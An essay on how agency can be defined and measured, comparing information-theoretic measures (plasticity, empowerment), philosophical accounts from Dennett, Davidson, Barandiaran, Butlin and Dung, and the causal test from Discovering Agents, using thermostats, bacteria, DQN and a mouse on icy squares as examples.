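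A thermostat with two readings and two outputs has a limit of 1 bit per step. The error-free thermostat with random readings reaches this limit through plasticity alone, so it has no empowerment. Abel and colleagues use a similar construction, in which the environment emits random symbols and the agent copies them, to prove that the limit is reachable. They assume at least as many possible observations as actions, and an observation window at least as long as the action window.

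They illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at the far left, chance alone sets the light, so the mouse can learn the most from it. At the far right, the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing new by looking at it. In the rooms between, the mouse's control over the light increases gradually from left to right.

The theorem applies only to one agent in one environment, with actual quantities measured over the same pair of windows, so it does not establish a general trade-off between adapting and steering. An animal could, for example, spend a morning learning and an afternoon acting on what it learned. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a write-up of Abel's March 2026 talk, Hadi (2026) also reports that an agent well below the limit can increase either quantity without reducing the other.

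### Testing the criterion

The criterion handles some cases well. A script that renames files every night without reading anything has no plasticity, so it is not an agent, even though it changes the disk. The weather-forecasting model has plasticity, because its forecasts depend on the measurements. But if nobody reads the forecasts, they can't affect later measurements, so the model has no empowerment. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) uses two small constructions to prove that being able to predict doesn't imply being able to influence, or the reverse. In one, a system observes a hidden string of bits perfectly, but its actions have no effect. In the other, a system fully controls a display but never learns anything about the hidden string.

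Estimates of the forecaster's empowerment from records can still be wrong. Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely each day, and that past weather gives no clue about tomorrow's. The forecaster is right 90% of the time because it also uses a barometer. An analyst who recorded only the forecasts and the weather would find about 0.53 bits per day of directed information from forecasts to weather, although changing a forecast would not change the weather. Adding the barometer's readings to the record makes this apparent influence disappear. In the discussion that Hadi describes, Abel gave a related warning that directed information can differ from causal influence.

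A model with frozen weights can still have plasticity, because a fixed rule can respond to observations. The amount depends on the time window, and Abel suggested that a language model might show high plasticity within one conversation and none over weeks or months without weight updates. Abel and colleagues also mention a variant that measures how much observations influence the policy instead of the actions. Under that variant, the thermostat and the frozen model both have zero plasticity. Whether they count as agents then depends on whether an agent only has to respond to observations or also has to change how it responds.

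*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) describes plasticity as "environment pressure on the agent", which is broader than adaptive pressure because it includes simple reactions such as the thermostat's.

Neither formula includes goals. A thermostat wired backwards has exactly the same plasticity and empowerment as a correctly wired one, because the formulas depend on how reliably signals go together, and swapping "on" and "off" doesn't change that. Abel acknowledged this gap at the talk. He raised the idea of treating reward as a special part of the observation and measuring how sensitive the agent is to it, but he thought this would still not show that the agent's adaptation and influence serve a goal.

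Almost any chatbot also meets the criterion. A program that repeats each message back to the user and adds a randomly chosen question has plasticity, because its outputs depend on the user's words. If the user's next message depends on the question, the program has empowerment too. At the talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that a language model trained only on text has high plasticity but low empowerment, because its outputs do not feed back to change the model. Abel was less sure that its empowerment is low, since what a model writes can influence people a great deal. He was right to hesitate, because his definition of empowerment requires only that outputs affect later inputs, as they do when a user replies.

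Abel and colleagues may not have intended the "if and only if" sentence as a firm claim, since they called it speculation and left a full conceptual analysis for later work. The introduction to the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, no longer includes the sentence but keeps a weaker claim, that a system entirely lacking either capacity probably lacks agency altogether. The objections about goals and chatbots don't refute that claim, because they concern systems that have both capacities.

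### Scales instead of a threshold

A threshold at zero puts a millionth of a bit in the same category as a thousand bits. It is also hard to apply, because estimates from a limited record are rarely exactly zero, even for unrelated signals. The amounts can be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. The language model that writes one continuation receives nothing afterwards, so its empowerment is zero. In the tool loop, the same weights might have a choice of eight commands, each with a reliably different result, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of potential empowerment at that step. We can compare these amounts to see how much the loop adds without deciding whether the model is an agent.

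Such comparisons work only if the observer keeps the windows and the lists of signals fixed. A thermometer that reports hundredths of a degree can carry more information than one that reports only cold or warm, even in the same room. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* notes that, for continuous signals, empowerment can depend on measurement resolution and can become infinite in an idealised case without noise.

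A higher score doesn't always mean more agency, either. Abel and colleagues tested simple learning programs on a choice between two options with uncertain payoffs. According to Hadi, plasticity fell as the programs chose more randomly, reaching zero when they ignored their observations completely. Empowerment rose when the programs started with more optimistic estimates of the payoffs, because they then tried both options. These results fit the intended meanings of the two measures, but the experiments were small.

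In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) built a method for finding policies that maximise plasticity. In a test environment with two states and two actions, the method settled on a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity. Its actual empowerment had to be zero because the policy was deterministic. Lucas and Precup note that their equation does not exactly match the original definition, since policies with equal values under the equation could differ in total plasticity.

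Their largest test used a grid of 35 squares with two rooms. In one room, the agent could move freely and every move had a predictable result. In the other, every action sent it to a random square. The agent headed for the random room, where it could control nothing but always had something new to respond to. Maximising plasticity alone can therefore lead a system to seek out noise. Lucas and Precup present the method as a step towards agents that balance plasticity with empowerment and reward.

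Wilson and colleagues use empowerment differently, as a scale to separate versions of a simulated agent with zero, intermediate and high agency. The agent is in a T-shaped maze, where it can go left, go right or check a cue, and may find cheese or get a shock. The researchers create the versions by changing parts of the agent's internal model. They calculate empowerment from the observations that the agent anticipates, so the score depends on the agent's model of the maze as well as on the maze itself. They do not rely on empowerment alone, since their definition of agency requires actions that follow rationally from the agent's beliefs and desires and that an observer can explain in terms of them.

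## What philosophers require of an agent

Most philosophers hold that an agent must be able to fail at something, but neither plasticity nor empowerment distinguishes success from failure. Philosophers disagree about where the standard for success comes from, and three simple systems illustrate the disagreement.

The first example is the thermostat, with its set point of 20 °C. The second is the bacterium *E. coli* in water that contains sugar. It alternates between straight runs and random tumbles, and tumbles less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so on average it drifts towards the sugar, although it never registers its own position. The third is DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. It receives the pixels on the screen, outputs joystick moves and gets the game score as its reward.

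### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move. She could take the physical stance and calculate what the voltages in its circuits will do. She could take the design stance, assume that the program works as its makers intended, and trace its instructions. Both would take far too long, so she takes the intentional stance. She treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows the position on the board, and works out what such a player would do.

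For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably across a wide range of cases, even if nothing inside it looks like a belief. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses a similar test for the most basic kind of goal-directedness and gives a pocket calculator as an example of a system that fails. Assuming that the calculator wants correct answers doesn't help predict its behaviour, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state.

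*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* applies the stance to a thermostat set to 65 °F. On this view, the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was colder than 65 and wanted it to be at 65. The paper also adds a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of those behaviours and only those, but saying that the animal wants food unites them. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism, such as a metal strip that bends as it cools, explains every switch it makes.

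The stance helps only slightly more with the bacterium, because the rule about tumbling explains its whole approach to sugar. The stance starts to be useful with DQN. DQN's moves on one screen look nothing like its moves on another, and nobody can predict them from its weights, but someone who assumes that it is trying to score points can predict much of what it does.

This account seems to make agency depend on the observer's ignorance, because a being that could calculate the path of every particle would never need to mention desires. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reprints part of Dennett's answer, a story about a Martian who can do this. An Earthling overhears a woman on the telephone and predicts that her husband will soon arrive with his boss and a bottle of wine. The Martian makes the same prediction from physics but cannot see how the Earthling made it. Dennett concludes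 that some patterns in human affairs impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", and that a Martian who knows only the physics misses them. Dung agrees that the patterns are objective features of behaviour, which people pick out from the intentional stance.

### Davidson and acting for reasons

Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) looks for agency in what produces the behaviour. On his view, a person acts for a reason if

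1. she wants some outcome and believes that behaving in this way would help to bring it about, and
2. this desire and this belief cause her behaviour.

The second condition is there because people can have reasons they don't act on. Suppose a man wants some fresh air and also wants to annoy his neighbour, and he knows that opening the window would do both. If he opens it only for the air, the difference between the two desires must be that only the desire for air moved him to act.

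Davidson later pointed out that a desire and a belief can cause behaviour without making it intentional. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that he could let go. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. For behaviour to be intentional, the desire and belief have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what that way is.

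The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this view as the standard theory of agency. It adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem capable of genuine agency, so a system that fails Davidson's conditions may still be an agent.

The thermostat does not meet these requirements because it has no separate belief and desire. The bend in its metal strip stands for both "it is cold" and "make it warmer", so neither can change without the other. Much the same is true of the bacterium. Davidson himself required even more, since he thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, which excludes dogs.

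DQN stores one number for each move in each situation, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. This number combines what the move leads to with how good that would be. Other reinforcement learners store the two separately. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes one called R-Max, which has a table of the situation predicted to follow each action and another of the reward predicted in each situation. R-Max adds up the predicted rewards along each path for a fixed number of steps and takes the first action on the best path. If someone changed only the rewards, R-Max would use the same predictions about the environment to choose different actions, much as a person with new desires uses her old beliefs to satisfy them.

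Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, concludes that systems of this kind can reasonably count as acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) uses nearly the same criterion for agency as a whole. It identifies the essential property of agency as the ability to model what would result from one's own possible actions. R-Max would meet this criterion, but DQN and the thermostat would not.

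Dung thinks this makes it too easy to count as acting for reasons. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain also calculates the outcomes of possible movements, but she can't reflect on those calculations and wouldn't give them as her reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can also consider its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He offers this as a sufficient condition and leaves open whether it is necessary. The condition shouldn't require reflection every time, because a driver who brakes for a child acts for a good reason without reflecting on it.

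### Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde on living agency

A different tradition starts from biology. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions:

1. Individuality: the system itself, and not an observer, marks off what belongs to it from its surroundings.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its interactions with those surroundings.
3. Normativity: it regulates the interactions according to norms of its own.

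A living cell's parts form a unit whether or not anyone groups them, because its chemical reactions sustain one another and build the membrane around them. Each reaction would run down if isolated from the rest. By contrast, an office worker's table, lamp and computer form a "workplace" only because her interests group them together.

Barandiaran and colleagues support this condition with a regress argument. If a system is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, then the observer must already be an individual. If the observer is an individual only because of another observer, the same question arises without end. At least some systems must therefore individuate themselves.

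Energy is not a reliable test of asymmetry. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, notes that a whispered word, which carries about a billionth of a joule, can send millions of people to another country, whereas pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. But a thermostat's tiny signal also releases a large amount of heat from a boiler, and a gliding bird acts while the wind does nearly all the work. Statistical measures of influence can fail too, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are doing the same thing physically for most of the way down.

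The authors' solution is to ask whether the system changes the terms on which it interacts:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, the system alters one of the conditions, *p*, during some interval T. The diver does this when her leg muscles push her off the rock, after which gravity takes over.

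For an activity to count as an agent's action, it must come from the agent and serve one of the agent's own norms. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person but serves no norm of theirs, so it isn't an action. A norm is something an individual can fail to meet. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the laws of physics, a bacterium can fail to reach food, and it dies if it fails often enough. A kitten has a norm of staying warm, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the one who acts.

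Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) count a bacterium that swims towards its food as an agent, and *Transforming Agency* (2024), which also applies this approach to language models, calls that case a widely accepted paradigm. The 2009 judgement, however, is about a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. If the swimming were a fixed reflex that ran the same way whether or not the cell needed sugar, its status would be unclear, and Barandiaran and colleagues list reflexes among their open problems.

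They don't say whether a thermostat is an agent, but their conditions exclude it because a manufacturer assembled it, an installer chose its set point, and it keeps working equally well in a cold room. DQN doesn't qualify either, because they explicitly refuse to treat a system that optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency. They don't require an agent to be alive, however, and allow that patterns of brain activity, habits or social roles might sustain themselves in a way that resembles metabolism.

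The definition is hard to apply outside biology. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), McGregor argued in 2016 that the conditions are hard to formalize mathematically and that it would be better to interpret systems from the outside with Dennett's intentional stance. The 2026 paper nevertheless keeps the idea that an agent determines its own norms.

### Butlin on learning from consequences

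Butlin's 2022 argument begins with Fred Dretske's theory that agency requires learning. For example, a bird might have an internal state that occurs when red pellets are in view. It pecks at some, finds them tasty and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The state now causes the pecking because it indicated pellets, so Dretske would say that a thought governs the behaviour. A thermostat also has an internal state that indicates the temperature and switches the heating on or off, but the thermostat never learned that connection.

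Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier that learned to assign pictures to 1,000 categories, meets them. Patterns of activity inside it indicate pandas, and training made those patterns produce the label "panda" because they indicate pandas. Yet AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. Its answers don't affect which picture it sees next, and its training corrects each answer separately. The weather-forecasting model learned in the same way.

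What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is sensitivity to instrumental value, the value of an output as a means to something later. He therefore calls a system an agent if and only if

1. it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning, and
2. that process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

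DQN meets both conditions through a method called Q-learning. Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total reward that will follow from action *a* in situation *s*. After each move, the method corrects the estimate in proportion to

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose that a game gives 10 points for opening a door and none for picking up the key, that all estimates start at zero, that γ is 0.9, and that each correction goes half of the way. Opening the door ends the game, so the first success gives an error of 10 and raises the estimate for that move to 5. The next time the program picks up the key on its way to the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The program now has a tendency to fetch a key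 that has never earned it a point.

Learning which of several slot machines pays best is not enough to make a system an agent by Butlin's standard, because pulling one lever doesn't change the options at the next turn. A robot that follows a programmed route through a maze also fails, because it never learned its turns, even though they are useful for what comes later. The thermostat fails because it never learned either. The bacterium inherited its way of finding sugar, so it fails too unless it turns out to learn in the sense he requires.

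That last verdict depends on the premise that agency requires learning, which Butlin mostly takes from Dretske. Dennett had asked why learning should make something an agent when evolution or design could set up the same connection between circumstances and behaviour. Butlin answers that without the requirement, plants and simple artefacts would count as agents, but grants that a full defence would need more. Natural selection, like learning, favours behaviour for its later effects, so someone who dropped the learning requirement but kept the rest could well count the bacterium as an agent.

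Butlin still counts a trained DQN with frozen weights as an agent, because its past learning explains its moves. Suppose that engineers record DQN's moves and use them as the correct answers for training a second network. The copy plays identically, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training never took the consequences of its moves into account. Since his account depends on history, he also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first.

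This is hard to believe if agency is supposed to help predict behaviour, since the two networks could have identical weights and never differ in what they do. But Butlin also cares about what makes a move a success or a mistake, and he thinks only a network's history can determine that.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung doubts that any one of these conditions deserves to be the whole definition. He describes a system's agency by five properties, each of which comes in degrees:

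- Goal-directedness: the system seeks certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs them. At a higher level, it compares possible outcomes before it acts, as R-Max does.
- Autonomy: it starts its own activity, and at a higher level it relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy: it affects the world without another's help.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time.
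- Intentionality: it acts for reasons in the demanding sense that involves beliefs and reflection.

A system needs some goal-directedness to score on any of the other dimensions. A robot that moves entirely at random may start by itself and knock over furniture, but Dung wouldn't call it an agent. Beyond that requirement, an agent can score high on some dimensions and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy.

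Dung places bacteria and reinforcement learners himself, and his criteria suggest the following profile for the thermostat.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Bacterium | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy | Minimal, never learns | Minimal | Higher, learns its moves |
| Efficacy | Heats a real room | Acts on its physical surroundings | Low, acts in a virtual world |
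| Planning | None | None | Minimal |
| Intentionality | None | None | None |

One system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. DQN scores higher than the bacterium on planning but lower on efficacy, so neither has more agency overall, and reporting only their total scores would hide this.

Dung also wants an account of agency to be neutral about origins, so that evolution, design and training can all produce agents. His own account isn't quite neutral, because he follows Butlin in counting sensitivity to instrumental value as planning only if the system learned it. The programmed maze robot therefore doesn't count as planning, while a robot that learned the same route does.

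The thermostat and the bacterium look very similar in this table, although Barandiaran and colleagues count only the bacterium as an agent. None of the five dimensions measures whether a system keeps itself in existence.

### Whose norm is it?

DQN's play can go well or badly as measured by its score, and the bacterium's behaviour can go well or badly as measured by its need for sugar. Butlin treats both kinds of standard as possible grounds for norms, while Barandiaran and colleagues insist that the norm arise from the system's own organisation. Most of the conflicting verdicts about which systems are agents come from this difference.

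The best argument for requiring self-maintenance is that it explains why a failure is a failure *for the system* and not just a disappointment to whoever set the target. If an engineer reverses the sign of DQN's reward and retrains it, the program learns to lose. Whether its play is then excellent or hopeless depends on which reward is used to judge it, but the program runs equally well either way, and nothing in it is better or worse off. A bacterium that swims away from sugar, by contrast, eventually falls apart, whatever an observer calls success.

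Butlin replies that a system's training history determines its goal. DQN fetches keys because fetching keys led to points, and that would remain true even if everyone who knew the game died. Philosophers of biology explain the functions of organs in a similar way. A heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood kept hearts in existence over generations. Reversing the reward and retraining DQN gives it a new history and therefore a new goal, so the goal is never up to the observer.

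Not every history of this sort creates a norm. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in limiting the claim to processes such as natural selection and learning from feedback, which build up complex ways of reaching an outcome reliably. A goal also requires learning that responds to how a sequence of actions affects reward, so the heart, which does not learn in this way, has a function but no goals.

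Trained goals also can't be ruled out just because they came from outside the system, since bacteria didn't choose to need sugar either. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this because their argument is about what keeps a system in existence now. A bacterium stays organised from one hour to the next only because of what it does, whereas a frozen DQN would remain unchanged on a disk for years.

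People often pursue ends that work against their survival. A hunger striker is plainly an agent, and her refusal to eat is plainly an action. Barandiaran and colleagues can account for her because they allow a person to sustain her habits, her social identity or the coherence of her life, as well as her body. But this makes their line between agents and other systems less sharp. While DQN is training, its play determines what experience it gets, and that experience strengthens some ways of playing and weakens others. Some of its habits may therefore sustain themselves too, though they no longer need sustaining once the weights are frozen.

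Dung adds that if an AI system behaved and functioned exactly as a human does, it would be implausible to deny it agency merely because of what it is made of. This is a good argument against requiring living cells, but not against requiring self-maintenance, because a machine could in principle maintain itself. It is a stronger objection to Butlin, whose copy of DQN functions exactly like the original.

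*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) discusses Suzuki's proposal for software agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A cryptographic key marks the program as an individual, sending transactions makes it a source of activity, and having to pay fees to persist gives it something to lose. The paper leaves open whether paying to exist can become the program's own norm or remains one that its designers imposed.

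The arithmetic agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market also had to pay to persist, but did nothing to avoid bankruptcy. Having to pay to persist is not enough for agency unless the system regulates its behaviour in response. A program that watched its balance and looked for paid work would come closer to being an agent. Someone could still object that a programmer wrote the rule "avoid bankruptcy", though after enough learning the program might no longer contain the rule in that form.

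The self-maintenance requirement adds little when predicting what a system will do. DQN reliably pursues points although its existence doesn't depend on them. The requirement matters more to whether anything is good or bad for the system. Judging by these cases, a trained goal is enough for a minimal kind of agency, but saying that the system has a stake in reaching that goal is a further claim.

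### The argument that agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues adopt the 2009 conditions but divide normativity into two, having a goal and adapting in order to reach it. They then use the conditions to reach a conclusion that Barandiaran and colleagues meant to avoid. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a system is an individual depends on where the observer draws its boundary.
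2. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer chooses.
3. Whether it has a goal depends on a standard for which goals are meaningful.
4. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.
5. An agent must meet all four conditions.
6. So whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's choices, which together make up a frame.

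Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary between an agent and its environment with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person who feels her way with a stick may count the stick as part of herself or as part of the world, depending on what she is doing. In a reinforcement learner, the boundary could enclose the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The choice can change which policy is best.

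The second premise concerns cases such as a wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it. Most people would say the source of the collapse is the ball and its operator, whereas the source of a bird's flapping is the bird itself. *Discovering Agents* offers a causal definition of agents that could make such judgements precise, but it can be applied only after someone has chosen the variables in the causal model. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that their equations also depend on the modeller, who can often choose whether to treat a factor as a condition that the system modulates or as one more variable.

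The broken thermostat example concerns the third premise. The thermostat always sets the room to 20 °C, whatever the room is like. An observer can describe it as having the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and could just as well describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Mathematics doesn't exclude such descriptions, because a reward function that gives zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal and so fits any system. The observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to dismiss an empty goal.

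The fourth premise extends Zadeh's point that every system is adaptive with respect to something. An observer may count any change in a system's output as adaptation, or only a change in the rule that produces it.

The premises about boundaries and goals cover nearly all agents or systems, the one about adaptation covers many, and the one about the source of action is only that some cases exist. The argument also has a gap, because an agent must meet all four conditions in the same frame. A rock might count as adaptive only in frames where its supposed goals count as meaningless, and then it would not be an agent in any frame. Whether a particular system counts as an agent depends on the frame only if the system meets all four conditions in at least one frame and fails to do so in another.

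Abel and colleagues could correctly reply that any measurement still has to assume some frame, but this is a weaker claim, because the choice of frame may not change the result. For example, someone who weighs a suitcase must decide whether to include the strap, but a suitcase ten kilograms over the limit is too heavy either way.

The regress argument from *Defining Agency* doesn't refute Abel and colleagues, either. It counts against the idea that observers make things into individuals. Their argument requires only that observers draw a boundary before they can judge, and a person can do that without someone first drawing a boundary around her.

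### From a choice to an arbitrary choice

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choices in a frame arbitrary. This could mean that the system's behaviour alone doesn't settle the choice, or that nobody has any reason to prefer one choice to another. Their examples support only the first meaning. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Her speed depends on the reference chosen, but once someone has chosen it, her speed is a matter of fact. The track is also the better choice for working out when she will arrive.

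Biology offers reasons of this kind for drawing boundaries. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether processes depend on one another and would run down alone. This test includes a bacterium's membrane but excludes Bohr's stick, which lasts without its owner. Using this test is also a choice, but a classification isn't arbitrary just because it depends on choosing what a word means. Not counting whales as fish depends on such a choice too, and it isn't arbitrary.

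Abel and colleagues allow that some frames may be better than others. They ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that Dennett's stance might supply one, which is to prefer the frame that predicts or explains best.

While a room stays at 20 degrees, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 fits two descriptions equally well: "it always outputs 20" and "it is trying to keep the room at 20". The descriptions make different predictions once someone leaves a window open and the room settles at 17. A system trying to keep the room at 20 would respond, as a working thermostat does by leaving the heating on for longer, but the broken one just repeats its output. The description with a goal therefore fails in exactly the cases where the goal would have mattered. Most attempts to attribute goals to a rock fail in the same way.

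However, predictive usefulness cannot rank every pair of frames. An observer can predict a working thermostat's behavior equally well by treating it as a device or as an agent. Usefulness also depends on who is predicting, since Dennett's Martian can predict behavior without attributing goals. And observers who draw a system's boundaries differently often predict different things. If one includes the heater in the system and another doesn't, the first predicts heat and the second predicts switching, and their predictions can't be scored on a common scale until they agree on what they want to know.

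So the observer has to specify what she wants to predict, from what information and with how much calculation. After that, the ranking depends on the system. Treating a human being as an agent ranks above the alternatives under almost any specification that people could actually use, and treating a rock as one does so under almost none. "Arbitrary" is too strong for those cases, but it is closer to the truth for the working thermostat, where much depends on taste.

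A ranking by prediction would not settle the dispute over norms, because Barandiaran and colleagues reject norms that exist only in an observer's judgement, however well that judgement predicts. The table shows how each account treats the three systems and which assumption produces the result.

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | DQN | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Barely | In a simple way | Yes | Agency is a pattern that talk of beliefs and desires predicts |
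| Davidson | No | No | No, though learners that plan with a model are in dispute | A belief and a desire must cause the behaviour |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | Yes, if its swimming depends on its metabolism | No | Norms must come from the system's own organisation |
| Butlin | No | No, unless it learns | Yes, even with frozen weights | The system must have learned from the later effects of its outputs |
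| Dung | Minimal on three dimensions | Minimal on three dimensions | Some degree on four dimensions | Agency has several parts, and each comes in degrees |
| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Each condition needs a choice by the observer |

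## A causal test: does behaviour change when its consequences change?

*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and five co-authors, defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a drainpipe doesn't fit, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

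The definition develops Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. If a system takes an action because of what the action leads to, it should act differently once it learns that the action leads to something else. The system doesn't need a living body or norms of its own. An experimenter can test for this by changing what the system's actions bring about, making sure the system can find out, and watching what it does. Plasticity and empowerment cannot replace this test, because a thermostat wired backwards gets the same scores as one wired correctly.

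### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. An experimenter finds the arrows by intervening, which means setting a variable from outside and looking for changes elsewhere. Barometer readings are correlated with rain, but pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" doesn't make it rain, so the graph has no arrow from the needle to the rain.

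The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Let D be its choice to go left or right, X the square where it ends up, and U whether it gets the cheese (1 if it does, 0 if not). The graph is

D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse has probability *p* = 0.75 of reaching the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one.

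In an ordinary causal graph, *p*, *q* and the mouse's way of choosing are fixed. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism variable for each of them, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on the variables that feed into it. M_D is the mouse's policy, M_X is the iciness of the floor and M_U is the distribution of the cheese. The experimenter can intervene on these too, and arrows can run between them. An arrow from M_U to M_D, for example, means that the mouse's policy depends on where the cheese tends to be. The definition is based on arrows like this one, which run from a consequence back to the choice that leads to it.

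Changing a mechanism differs from changing a single outcome. If the experimenter picks the mouse up after it has chosen and puts it on the right, she has changed X in one trial, and the mouse could not take this into account. If she changes the ice for every trial and lets the mouse get used to it, she has changed the mechanism M_X.

### When the mouse should switch

The mouse can get the cheese by ending up where it meant to go, if the cheese is there, or by slipping towards cheese on the other side:

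P(cheese | right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With the original numbers, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Going left gives 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the two figures change places, and a mouse that knows about the move should go left. The advantage of right over left is

P(cheese | right) − P(cheese | left) = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

so the best choice flips whenever exactly one of the two probabilities crosses one half.

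| Situation | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (*q* = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice slightly worse (*p* = 0.6) | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |
| Ice usually sends it the wrong way (*p* = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Experimenter always puts it on the right | 0.90 | 0.90 | No difference |

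The third row shows that an agent doesn't have to respond to every change. According to the Alignment Forum post about *Discovering Agents*, the mouse will adapt if it knows the ice has become more slippery, but with these numbers it has no reason to adapt until it slips more than half the time. An experimenter who made the ice only slightly more slippery and saw no change in the mouse's behaviour would learn nothing about whether it is an agent.

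In the last row, the experimenter has stopped the mouse's choice from affecting its position. Moving the cheese to the left would lower both chances from 0.90 to 0.10, so the mouse would still have no reason to prefer either choice. A system that changed its choice anyway would be reacting to the cheese's location for some reason other than getting the cheese.

### Terminal edges

The mouse's policy responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, although only the cheese matters to it for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting variables off from their effects. To cut off a variable, the experimenter changes the mechanisms of everything it directly affects so that they ignore it, and she does so in a way that the mouse can learn about. They call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V a terminal edge if

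1. V's mechanism can still respond to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything else, and
2. V's mechanism never responds to W's mechanism when V no longer affects anything else.

Suppose an experimenter gives the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it ends up. The mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats, so its policy stops responding to the ice. The arrow from M_X to M_D therefore fails condition 1 and isn't terminal. The arrow from M_U to M_D meets condition 1 because getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph to cut.

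Condition 2 tests whether the policy adapts because of the choice's consequences. When the experimenter puts the mouse on the right whatever it chooses, the mouse's policy stops responding to the cheese's location, as the condition requires. The arrow from M_U to M_D is therefore terminal.

### The two algorithms

The first algorithm finds the mechanised graph from experiments. It takes each ordered pair of variables, holds all the other variables fixed and varies the first of the pair. If the second changes at any setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has six variables and so 30 ordered pairs. Seven of these get arrows: the two in the original graph, one from each mechanism to its own variable, and two from the ice and the cheese to the mouse's policy. The algorithm then tests each arrow between mechanisms against the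 two conditions and labels the terminal ones.

The second algorithm turns the result into a game graph, a diagram that sorts variables into decisions, utilities and chance events. A utility is an outcome that an agent acts to increase. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge starts from its mechanism. All other variables are chance events. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance event. In a graph where nothing adapts, the algorithm finds no decisions and therefore no agent.

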